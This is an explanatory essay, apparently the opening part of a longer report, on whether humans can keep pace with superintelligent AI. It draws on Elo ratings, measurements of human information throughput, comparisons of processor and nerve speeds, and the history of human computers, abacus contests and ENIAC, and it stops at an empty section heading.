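# Can humans keep pace with superintelligence? What calculation, chess and other contests with machines show

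## What is being compared, and what keeping pace would mean

For about a century machines have outdone people at one mental task after another. Calculators, first mechanical and then electronic, took over arithmetic, and in 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. People still budget and build bridges, using machines for the arithmetic. The psychologist Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play chess than ever before. Some AI companies now aim to build systems that would be better than people at nearly every mental task. The question is what the record of arithmetic and chess implies for such systems. Some commentators find the record reassuring. Others reply that a chess computer leaves the rest of life to people only because it can do nothing but play chess, a limit the new systems would not have.

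### Superintelligence and superhuman skill

Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word common with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it similarly, as an intellect far cleverer than even the most gifted human brain in almost all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative scientific work.

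The breadth is essential. A pocket calculator beats every living person at long division, so if superintelligence meant only doing better than humans at something, the calculator would already have it. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a page critical of the whole discussion, makes this point and adds that sniffer dogs would qualify too. (It also relays the objection of the machine-learning researcher François Chollet that intelligence is always specialised, which would make the idea of a superintelligence incoherent.)

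Morris and colleagues proposed a grid in 2024 that rates AI systems separately on skill and on breadth, from narrow to general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe its skill levels: a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at the 90th, a "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" one above all humans. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero are superhuman and narrow, while artificial superintelligence is marked "not yet achieved". Calculator software is in the bottom row, for things that are not AI. That is a sensible way to classify AI, but a calculator outperforms a clerk at arithmetic whether or not it counts as AI. The top row also groups systems that barely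 beat the best human with systems that win every time, a difference that matters to anyone trying to keep up.

Writers disagree about whom the machine has to beat. Bostrom's 1998 definition compares it with individual brains. He denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences because, although they do things no single person can, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, require a system to be more capable than large organisations of humans. A system could therefore meet Bostrom's definition by outdoing every individual person, yet get less done than a firm with ten thousand employees. The difference matters because people seldom supervise anything important alone. Genewein and colleagues also warn against taking the term to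 mean omnipotence.

*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets out the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in the 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world seems slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on jobs that can be split into parts. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it as vastly outperforming any current cognitive system overall, which rules out today's companies. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The reading-group summary compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

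Whether people can keep up depends partly on the form superintelligence takes. Given enough time, a person could in principle follow every step taken by a mind that was merely faster. A very large collective might produce work that was perfectly intelligible piece by piece, but too much for anyone to read. Extra time may not help at all against a difference in quality. Bostrom thought that any of the forms could in time develop the technology for the others, so a system might not stay in one form for long. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks doubted this. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he argued that AI had improved because of better theories and larger capacity, not faster processors alone, and that a superfast diplomat would probably not be a great success. His first point now looks partly wrong, since Genewein and colleagues report that added computing power has improved AI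 systems quite predictably, at least over a limited range. But more computing power is not the same as faster thought, and the diplomat remains a fair example.

### Four senses of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean at least four things. One is unaided competition, in which a person matches the machine's performance without its help. A chess match tests this. A taxi driver who finds the quickest route from memory as reliably as a navigation app also keeps pace in this sense.

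Useful contribution is a lower standard, which is met when a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. At a shop counter, for example, the cash register adds up the prices, while the cashier notices a wrong price label and deals with the customer. Stafford, following the economist David Autor, uses the same example to argue that a person can remain useful alongside a machine but earn less because of it. Adding up was a skilled part of the job, so once the register did it, more people could do the rest and cashiers lost bargaining power over pay. Testing for useful contribution also requires a comparison with the machine alone. It is much easier to show that a person does better with a machine than without one, but that doesn't establish whether the person improved on what the machine could do alone.

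Checking means that people can understand or verify the machine's work fast enough to act on it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in a minute or two by looking along the rows, columns and boxes. Someone who could never have solved the puzzle can do this as well as an expert. Much other work is harder to check. A patient cannot confirm a diagnosis by looking at it, and even a sound check is useless if it takes a week and the decision is due tomorrow.

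Keeping control means that people and their institutions retain the final say over what happens, regardless of who is more skilled. For example, a patient decides whether to have an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it.

People can lose to a machine in one of these senses without losing in the others. No customer can add as fast as the cash register, yet the customer can check the receipt and spot a coffee at forty pounds, the cashier still contributes, and the shop's owner can replace the register whenever she likes. In a 1951 passage that Wilks quotes, the computer pioneer Alan Turing supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people do, and that people might still keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he wrote, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". People can also lose control without being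 outperformed. If a bank lets mediocre software decide on loans and forbids its branch managers to overrule it, a manager who judges applicants just as well as the software no longer makes the decision.

The four senses depend on one another more than the everyday examples suggest. An off switch is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it, so control requires some ability to check the system. The patient who knows nothing about surgery relies on other surgeons, hospital inspectors and courts that can call expert witnesses. If a system greatly exceeded every human expert, no human could check it as an equal, and people would have to rely on other machines or slower methods.

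Bostrom's definition of superintelligence creates a further difficulty because it includes social skill, whereas a chess engine (a program that plays chess) has no abilities away from the board. People keep control of things partly by persuading, bargaining and planning. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. If that is right, people cannot take control over a cleverer party for granted. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likens dealing with a superintelligence to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted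 in AI Myths). In Good's account, people keep control with the machine's help, which puts them in a far weaker position than the shop owner, who can get rid of the cash register without its help.

### The Elo rating

Unaided competition has one great advantage for research: where a task produces winners and losers, there is a good way to measure the gap. Chess players use the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that takes its name from Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master. From the ratings of two players one can calculate the score that each should expect. For a player with rating Ra against an opponent with rating Rb, the expected score per game is

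E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. With equal ratings, the exponent is 0 and E is 1/2. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and E is 1/11, so the weaker player should expect about 9 points from 100 games. That could be nine wins or eighteen draws, with every other game lost. At a gap of 800 points, E falls to 1/101, or about one point in 100 games. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula, and the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), calls the scale arbitrary.

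The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* defines a player's new chess rating as the old rating plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. FIDE sets K at 10 for players who have reached 2400 and at 40 for newcomers, so newcomers' ratings move much faster.

The calculation also works in reverse, from a score to a rating. If someone scores 25 points in 100 games against opponents rated 2800, FIDE's conversion table puts their performance 193 points lower, at 2607 for that event. For a score of zero, FIDE lists a difference of 800 points by convention but describes the true figure as "necessarily indeterminate". So when a person loses every game to an engine, the result shows that the engine is stronger but not by how much. One remedy is a handicap match, in which the stronger side starts at a disadvantage, for example without a knight. If the weaker side then scores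 some points, the result can again be converted into a rating difference.

Actual games depart a little from the formula. At a gap of 400 points, the formula gives the weaker player 9 points in a hundred, and FIDE's official table gives 8. In *The Elo rating system*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2011) examined 1.54 million games that FIDE had rated between October 2007 and August 2010. In the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400, the weaker players scored 11.8 points in a hundred. Across the whole range of gaps, the favourites performed as if their advantage were about five-sixths of what the ratings showed. Weaker players still scored some points at much larger gaps. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports a later count by Sonas of 199 games in which players rated between 2600 and 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The weaker side took 7 points. The formula would give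 them about 6 if every gap had been 600, and all the gaps were wider than that.

A more serious limit is that a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced it. Engines earn many of their ratings against other engines, so an engine's rating and a grandmaster's may look comparable even though few games connect them. Elo ratings also cover only unaided competition. They do not measure whether a person improves on an engine's choice of move, understands it, or has any say in what the engine is for.

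### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on the other senses of keeping pace has to come from elsewhere, and the sources can disagree without any of them being wrong. Laboratory measurements isolate a single ability, such as how fast a person can react or how much they can hold in mind, so they are weak evidence of what people achieve with notes, colleagues and a month to spare. Work records show what happened to whole occupations, but wages, prices and habit shaped those outcomes along with skill. Matches give clear scores in games with fixed rules, and handicap games add an estimate of the size of the gap, though in units that apply only to that game. Experiments on human–machine teams directly test whether people contribute anything useful, but much depends on who the people were and whether the researchers also tested the machine alone. In trials on open-ended tasks, such as writing a program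 or a proof, somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer, and if the judges are human, the trial partly tests their ability to check. Observation of systems in use comes closest to the question of control but usually lacks a comparison group. Dates matter for every kind of evidence, since a finding that people improved on one year's machines may not hold for the next year's.

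## Measured limits of human thought

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a way to measure information, and within a few years psychologists were applying it to people. The unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four takes 2 bits, and one among a thousand takes about 10. A person's throughput is how many bits of information they turn into chosen actions per second.

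### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected results from laboratory experiments, record books and competitions covering most of a century. They concluded that human throughput is about 10 bits per second across very different tasks. A typical American home downloads about 262 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024).

Their simplest example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, each character might seem to carry nearly 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter, and Shannon put the real uncertainty at about 1 bit per character. So the rate is

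2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists depend on that predictability, and they slow down sharply when they copy random letters. The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, since that doesn't affect the copy. Zheng and Meister explained the calculation more intuitively in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second and that picking one of them takes about 10 bits.

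Slow fingers do not explain the result. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. A recent record holder spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which works out at 11.8 bits per second before he had made a single turn blindfolded. Other rates in the survey range from about 5 to 50:

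| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Top-level Tetris | about 7 |
| Listening to a talk in English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Naming objects flashed for half a second | 30–50 |

The senses can take in far more. Zheng and Meister calculate that each of the roughly 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. They round the sensory total to 10^9, a hundred million times what the typist uses. These figures are the most that the cells could carry. The cells carry much less when a person looks at a white wall, and the optic nerve passes on no more than about a tenth of the maximum.

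### Disputes over the figure

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the 10-bit figure as contested and lists other estimates, including an older one of about 40 bits per second for conscious processing, compared with 10^7 for vision. *Searching for the Majority* (2008) gives up to 50 bits per second for the conscious mind. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) reached a lower estimate in a laboratory study, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. They varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how long people saw them. From the accuracy of the answers, they estimated a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the process that selects what reaches conscious attention.

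These studies did not all measure the same thing, and Zheng and Meister consider many of their numbers accurate only to within a factor of two. It makes more sense to read "10 bits per second" as "somewhere between 3 and 50". With the older figures for vision and conscious processing, the ratio of input to output is about 250,000 instead of a hundred million, which is still enormous.

A more serious objection is that the survey leaves out much of what brains do. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Meister accepts that the tasks were mostly conscious. He replies in Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that more might happen unconsciously in principle,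 but that he knows of no case in which someone demonstrably learned or responded much faster that way.

Zheng and Meister also answer the suggestion that the eyes absorb a great deal of detail without our noticing. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual wiring adapted to a world where the orientations of lines spanned about 40 degrees instead of 180. Even if the adaptation was perfect, the wiring gained only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits, from a whole upbringing. This is a good answer about learning, but it doesn't cover walking, where the brain must keep correcting the body's balance. That omission matters a great deal for building a robot, but much less for reading a contract or following a proof, which people do consciously.

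The economist Colin Camerer, also quoted in Neith's article, suspects that experiments are too simple to show what the brain's decision-making areas can do. He would like to see studies of harder tasks at which some people become extraordinary. Bits are a poor measure of difficulty. Picking one of 32 lamps or one of 32 legal chess moves takes 5 bits, but the chess move may also take twenty minutes of thought and ten years of prior study.

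The estimate has held up well enough for conscious tasks that others have built on it. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), for example, applies it to brain–computer interfaces, where it implies that a faster connection alone would not make the user think faster.

### Memory, attention and reaction time

People can also keep very little in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is limited to seven items, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. Grouping matters because the limit applies to chunks, not raw information. Most people cannot hold the digits 106619452001 individually, but grouped as the years 1066, 1945 and 2001 they make only three chunks. Training enlarges the chunks far more than it increases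 the number a person can hold, so an expert can keep much more of a familiar problem in mind than a novice can.

Attention is also limited. When two tasks compete, people have to finish choosing a response to the first before they can choose one to the second. Psychologists call the resulting delay the psychological refractory period. *Artificial Stupidity* lists it as one of three main bottlenecks, along with the capacity of visual short-term memory and the attentional blink, a brief lapse in conscious perception. People at a party can follow one conversation but not five. Zheng and Meister point out that chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would give a player a great advantage.

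Nobody knows why people can't think many thoughts in parallel, which Meister called "a deep mystery" in Scientific American. A shortage of neurons seems an unlikely reason, since one realistic simulation of simple decision-making needed only 2,000, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 fruit flies. Meister said that if people could have 1,000 parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each, the gap in information rate between the senses and behaviour would be much smaller.

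In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to respond to one of up to ten lamps and found that their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. In later versions of the experiment, people processed about 5 bits per second, so each doubling of the options added about a fifth of a second. That delay is hardly noticeable in conversation but very long in automated trading. Hick's task involved hardly any movement, so Paul Fitts devised another in which people moved quickly between targets. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how he converted the difficulty of reaching each target into bits and divided by the time taken. His best performers reached 10 to 12 bits per second.

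### Nerves, chips and clock speed

Electronics is far faster than nerve tissue. Fast nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, while signals in wires travel at more than half the speed of light. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) gives typical firing rates of 1 to 100 times a second for the brain's synapses and a clock speed of about a billion ticks a second for a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI systems. Simply dividing the clock speed by the firing rate would suggest that machines think ten million to a billion times faster than people.

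Erdil's point is that this division is misleading, because almost nothing useful happens in one tick. On the A100, a widely used GPU, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The basic operation of a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers, and the chip needs about 100 microseconds to do one such multiplication efficiently. A typical model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each has to wait for the one before. So the model needs

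200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

for every token it writes. (A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.) That allows 50 tokens a second.

A neuron can fire in a few thousandths of a second, but a person takes several tenths of a second to choose between two lamps. Erdil roughly estimates that the brain has as much raw computing power as the H100, which was NVIDIA's newest AI chip at the time. The brain uses 20 watts, compared with the chip's 700.

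A better comparison is between the speeds at which people and models handle text. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) gives the reading speed of good adult readers as 200 to 400 words a minute, or 4.4 to 8.9 tokens a second. Typists rarely exceed 120 words a minute, or 2.7 tokens a second, according to the same paper. A comfortable speaking rate is 160 words a minute, or 3.6 tokens a second. A model writing 50 tokens a second is therefore about six to eleven times as fast as a good reader, fourteen times as fast as a speaker and nineteen times as fast as a typist. These advantages are large but far smaller than a factor of ten million.

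Erdil calculated his figure of 50 for general-purpose chips in early 2024, and it is probably low for 2026 hardware. A commenter on his post argued that purpose-built chips could run a brain-like network about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil thought this speculative, partly because signals would need time to cross so much silicon. The essayist Gwern (2025), in *llms can be faster*, sees demonstrations on specialised low-delay chips as a hint of the speeds to come. In his view, AI systems could end up much faster than people even if they never become much more intelligent, because no law of nature limits them to human speed.

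A model's writing speed can overstate how fast it thinks, because it may write several pages to reach an answer that a person sees at a glance. But the 50 tokens are for a single stream of text. The same chip can serve many streams at once, while a person can read only one report at a time.

### How limits shape human intelligence

A mind with little speed and memory has to work differently from one with plenty of both. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of what people regard as intelligence is a response to limited time, computation and communication.

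People have less than a million hours to learn everything they know, so they need to learn from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long. Machines can learn from as much data as their builders will pay for. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens in 2020, and Griffiths estimates that saying that many words aloud would take more than 5,000 years.

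Each person has one brain of fixed size, which limits how much they can compute, so people break problems into parts. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube, for example, work in stages, using sequences they have memorised. Their method takes about 50 moves and fits in a short booklet. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 moves are enough from any position, but listing the shortest solutions would take a gigantic table with little pattern.

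Human communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. According to Griffiths, this limit gave rise to language, teaching, writing, the division of labour and institutions such as scientific journals, which let people build on what others learned. One AI system can directly pass what it has learned to another.

Griffiths concludes that machines without these limits will probably have a different kind of intelligence from people. A machine that doesn't need stages or explanations may produce answers that nobody can follow, but people can still check some of them. The table, for example, doesn't show why the third of its twenty moves is a good one, but anyone can make the moves and see whether they solve the cube.

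### Room above the human level

If biology sets these limits, machines may be able to go well beyond them. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) drew on research into human experts, which found that they seldom compare every option. Through practice with good feedback, they build mental representations that let them recognise a situation and see what to do. When the situation is unfamiliar, they simulate it mentally. The psychologist Gary Klein found that these simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, and he suspected that working memory was the reason. A machine could handle thousands of variables, though Sotala cautions that a mind's working memory is not like a computer's, and adding memory chips might not expand it.

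The main counterargument is that the world itself limits prediction. Uncertainty accumulates as a forecast reaches further ahead, so beyond some point extra computing power hardly helps. Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who considers this a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. Weather forecasting, for example, was largely guesswork before better theory made it a skilled profession. Human brains are limited by such things as the width of the birth canal, the energy that neurons use and the speed of nerve signals. It would be a strange coincidence if greater intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these allow.

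He also cites a long-running American study of exceptionally able young people. Even within the top 1% of ability, the more able tended to achieve more. In the highest quarter of this group, 32% earned a doctorate and 7.5% held patents, compared with 20% and 3.8% in the lowest quarter. This is evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering somewhere within the human range. However, the study doesn't cover ability above that range, and the most able may also have had better schools and more encouragement.

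The newsletter essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025) considers whether human scientists are already near the limit of how cleverly anyone can run a research programme. It calls the idea coherent but finds no evidence for it. The same judgement seems fair for human ability in general. There is probably a good deal of room above the human level, but nobody has measured how much.

### Understanding, given enough time

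In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any possible explanation. He compares people to computers, any of which can run any program that another can run if it has enough time and memory. On this view, one mind can exceed another only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with paper and computers.

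The history of science gives the claim some support. People have come to understand the insides of stars and the behaviour of atoms, although this knowledge would have been of no use to their early ancestors, and nobody has yet produced an explanation that is clearly beyond human reach. The step from computing to understanding is less secure. A patient clerk could work through a chess program by hand and arrive at its move without knowing why the move was good. Chimpanzees would not grasp algebra however long they had, so there must be at least one threshold between kinds of mind. Deutsch believes that people have crossed the only one that matters, whereas Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence requires a higher one. Laboratory rates cannot settle this, because they measure how quickly people do things they can already do.

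Even if Deutsch is right, his argument does not solve the problem of speed. Erdil estimates that a leading language model of early 2024 needed at least 100 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than 3,000 years. In practice, people would look for a shorter explanation instead of following every operation, but Deutsch's claim does not guarantee that they would find one before the decision is due.

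Groups can overcome some of their members' individual limits. Thousands of engineers can design an aircraft that none of them could design alone, but they can share what they know only as fast as they can talk and read. A model writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce about 1.2 billion words a year. Someone reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 36 million. It would take 33 such people just to read the model's output, without checking it. Fewer would be enough if software picked out the passages that mattered, or if the work was as easy to check as a solved Rubik's Cube.

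## Arithmetic: from human computers to electronic ones

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living. Astronomers, navigators, insurers and armies needed far more arithmetic than one person could do, so they hired roomfuls of computers and divided the work among them. The records of these offices, and a few speed trials against machines, show how people fell behind at arithmetic and which parts of the work they kept.

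### Offices of human computers

One of the most ambitious offices opened in Paris during the French Revolution, when the engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce huge tables of logarithms for the new metric system. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) reports that he had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight skilled calculators turned them into starting numbers and instructions, and some seventy or eighty workers did the arithmetic. De Prony recalled in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* that these workers needed only "the first two rules of arithmetic", addition and subtraction.

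The method of differences made this possible. The English mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines, demonstrated one of them in 1822 on the formula x² + x + 41. Starting from x = 0, the values are 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The gaps between them are 2, 4, 6 and 8, growing by 2 each time. To find the next value without squaring anything, a worker adds 2 to the last gap to get 10, then adds 10 to 61 to get 71. Logarithms are less regular, but the method is accurate enough over a short stretch. Prony's skilled calculators therefore supplied new starting numbers for every two hundred entries, and the workers filled in the rest.

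Daston reports that each worker did about 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, which would be one every 36 seconds in a ten-hour day. They worked at this pace with numbers that ran to fourteen decimal places or more, and they had to write everything down.

The Mathematical Tables Project, which began in New York in 1938 to give unemployed people work, employed about 450 people at its peak. *Prehistory*, published by the American standards agency NIST, describes how a committee under the mathematician Gertrude Blanch broke each calculation into steps and prepared worksheets. Most of the human computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two divided. The computers did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black and negative ones in red. They followed the rules on a wall sign, which were that black plus black makes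 black and red plus red makes red. If a sum mixed the colours, they passed the sheet to another group.

The historian David Alan Grier, in Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005), describes the recruits as homeless people and their supervisors as mathematicians with advanced degrees whom nobody else would hire because they were women, Jewish, black or disabled. According to Grier's *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* (1998), most earlier offices had employed educated assistants who could work independently. Even so, Grier (2017) found no office that worked like a true assembly line. The computers usually picked up worksheets from a central place and seldom had to make a decision.

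The planners took charge of checking. Having two people do the same sum was unreliable. Babbage pointed out that people working independently from the same faulty tables would make the same errors, and a friend of his had corrected more than 500 mistakes in one respected volume of astronomical tables. By 1870, Grier explains, good offices checked a calculation by a different method, and the usual one came to be the method of differences in reverse, subtracting each entry from the next. If someone miscopies the 47 in Babbage's table as 48, the differences become 2, 5, 5 and 8. They no longer grow by 2 each time, so the checker knows roughly where the mistake is without recalculating the table. Less skilled computers could do the subtractions, but the planners interpreted the results.

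### Machines that waited for fingers

Babbage wanted machinery to do the work of Prony's largest group. He thought this would cut the staff from ninety-six to twelve. His letter of 1822 describes an early race between a person and a calculating machine, in which a friend tried to write down the values of x² + x + 41 as a small working model produced them. At first the friend "rather more than kept pace with the engine", but once the values reached four digits the machine was at least as fast. In other trials it produced 33 and 44 digits a minute. The friend was only copying, and Babbage doubted that many people could copy at that rate for hours.

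He never finished the full-sized machine. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the industry began to grow in the 1870s. By 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs was advertising that a clerk earning eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a set of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with one of its adding machines. Burroughs had an interest in the result, but a sixfold speedup is believable for a machine that did the adding and left the clerk to press the keys. In this report's terms, the clerk made a useful contribution because no machine could do the job without him. Daston thinks that calculating machines may even have increased the number of people employed in large calculations.

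The abacus could still beat such machines in 1946. The American army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest in Tokyo between Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion abacus operator from the postal savings bureau, and Private Thomas Nathan Wood, whom the army had selected as its most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. Kojima's *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory* dates the contest to 12 November, but a newspaper quoted in the book says it was on a Monday, which would be the 11th. Matsuzaki won 4 points to 1, losing only in multiplication and winning in addition, subtraction, division and a mixed set of problems.

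Addition was the most one-sided event. The men had to add 50 numbers of three to six digits. Matsuzaki took 75 seconds in the first heat and 76 in the second, while Wood took 120 and 118. The multiplication result is doubtful. History of Information's *A Soroban Beats an Electric Calculator* lists Wood as the winner of the first and third heats, but in Kojima's table Matsuzaki finished the first heat 37 seconds sooner with the same number of correct answers.

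Both devices were limited by how fast a person could enter numbers, and the abacus won because moving the beads to enter a number also adds it to the total. Wood had to key in each number before the motor could add it, and a faster motor would not have sped up his typing. If the numbers averaged four and a half digits, Matsuzaki entered 3 digits a second and Wood slightly under 2. Matsuzaki's rate is equivalent to 10 bits a second, the typical human throughput described in the previous section. The calculator came closer in multiplication, where a few keystrokes set off a lot of arithmetic.

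Few people could use an abacus as well as Matsuzaki. Nordhaus looked at the requirements for Japanese abacus licences in the 1950s and concluded that someone with the lowest grade of licence was only about 10% faster than a person with pencil and paper. The electric calculator was probably the better choice for an ordinary clerk.

### ENIAC and the shell in flight

By the time of the contest, the Americans already had ENIAC, an electronic computer with 18,000 vacuum tubes. It needed no manual operation once a calculation had started. The army had paid for it to produce firing tables, which listed the angle gunners should use for a given distance, and it was ready in February 1946.

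*Programming men and machines* (Bullynck, 2015) describes how human computers at the army's Aberdeen Proving Ground had done the job since the First World War. They calculated the shell's path in short intervals. For each interval, the computer took the shell's horizontal and vertical speeds from a sheet, looked up their squares in a table and added them. The computer then looked up the air resistance for that total in a second table and used a third to correct it for altitude. From this the computer worked out how much the shell had slowed, entered its new speed and position on the sheet, and started the next line.

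According to the American Physical Society, a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate the trajectory of a shell that flew for 60 seconds. The differential analyser, which solved the equations mechanically, took 15 minutes. ENIAC took 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours for the hand calculation, so ENIAC was between 1,440 and 2,400 times as fast as a person. The 12-hour figure fits better with Bullynck's estimate that the differential analyser was about fifty times as fast as a person. He also notes that the analyser was less accurate than people working by hand, so before ENIAC the army had to choose between speed and accuracy.

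ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second and would have added up the Tokyo column in a hundredth of a second. Its advantage on trajectories was smaller, partly because it did more arithmetic than a person would. Human computers saved work by using a subtle method with long intervals, while ENIAC used a simpler method with very short intervals, which suited its high speed and small memory.

People still had to set up each problem beforehand with cables and switches. ENIAC then went through the steps by itself, repeating them as needed. At first it could not hold its instructions in memory as a modern computer does. Engineers later rewired it to read them from its function tables, which made it slower but much easier to program. Waiting for anything outside the electronics slowed ENIAC down considerably. Reading one punched card took half a second, enough time for 2,500 additions. If a person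 had taken seven seconds to do a single sum in the middle of the calculation, ENIAC could have done 35,000 in the meantime.

### People and machines on one scale

The economist William Nordhaus put manual calculation and two centuries of machines on a single scale. His unit is a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He compared the earliest devices by addition time, and later ones with formulas that also account for features such as multiplication speed, memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles. Modern computers do much more than arithmetic, so he rated them with standard test programs and linked the different measures into one series.

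The Tokyo contest shows how a conversion works. Adding 50 numbers takes 49 additions, so a person working at the standard rate would need

49 additions × 7 seconds = 343 seconds

Matsuzaki needed about 75 seconds. Dividing 343 by 75 gives 4.6, close to Nordhaus's estimate that a champion with an abacus has four and a half times the power of manual calculation. Wood averaged 119 seconds with his calculator, which gives him 2.9 times the power of manual calculation.

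For each period, Nordhaus gives the power of the median machine in his sample:

| Period | Computing power (manual calculation = 1) |
|---|---|
| Late 19th century | 6.5 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 |
| 1940s | 1,670 |
| 1950s | 118,000 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million |
| 1980s | 150 million |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion |

The median machine of the 1940s could therefore do in one second what took 28 minutes by hand. A machine of 2000–2006 could do more than 26,000 years of manual calculation in a second.

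Nordhaus concludes that computing improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times from manual calculation to 2006, depending on the measure. His detailed table gives a slightly different range, with improvements of 2.05 trillion times in speed, 7.1 trillion in computing per dollar after inflation, and 73 trillion in the cost of computing relative to wages. Almost all of this came after the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as powerful as a skilled clerk. From 1945, performance for a given price rose by an average of 45% a year. The break in the trend fits best at 1944, although the data do not clearly distinguish that year from those on either side.

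The early figures are rough. Estimates for the same machine differ by as much as a factor of three, which matters when comparing an adding machine with a clerk but hardly affects a total in the trillions. Nordhaus may also have introduced an error each time he linked one measure to the next. To check, he had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion in the linked series, which is good agreement over such a large range.

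The scale does not measure how much people gained from the extra arithmetic. As calculation became cheaper, people used it for less and less valuable purposes, and Nordhaus warns against treating the increase in computing power as an equal increase in welfare.

### What became of the computers

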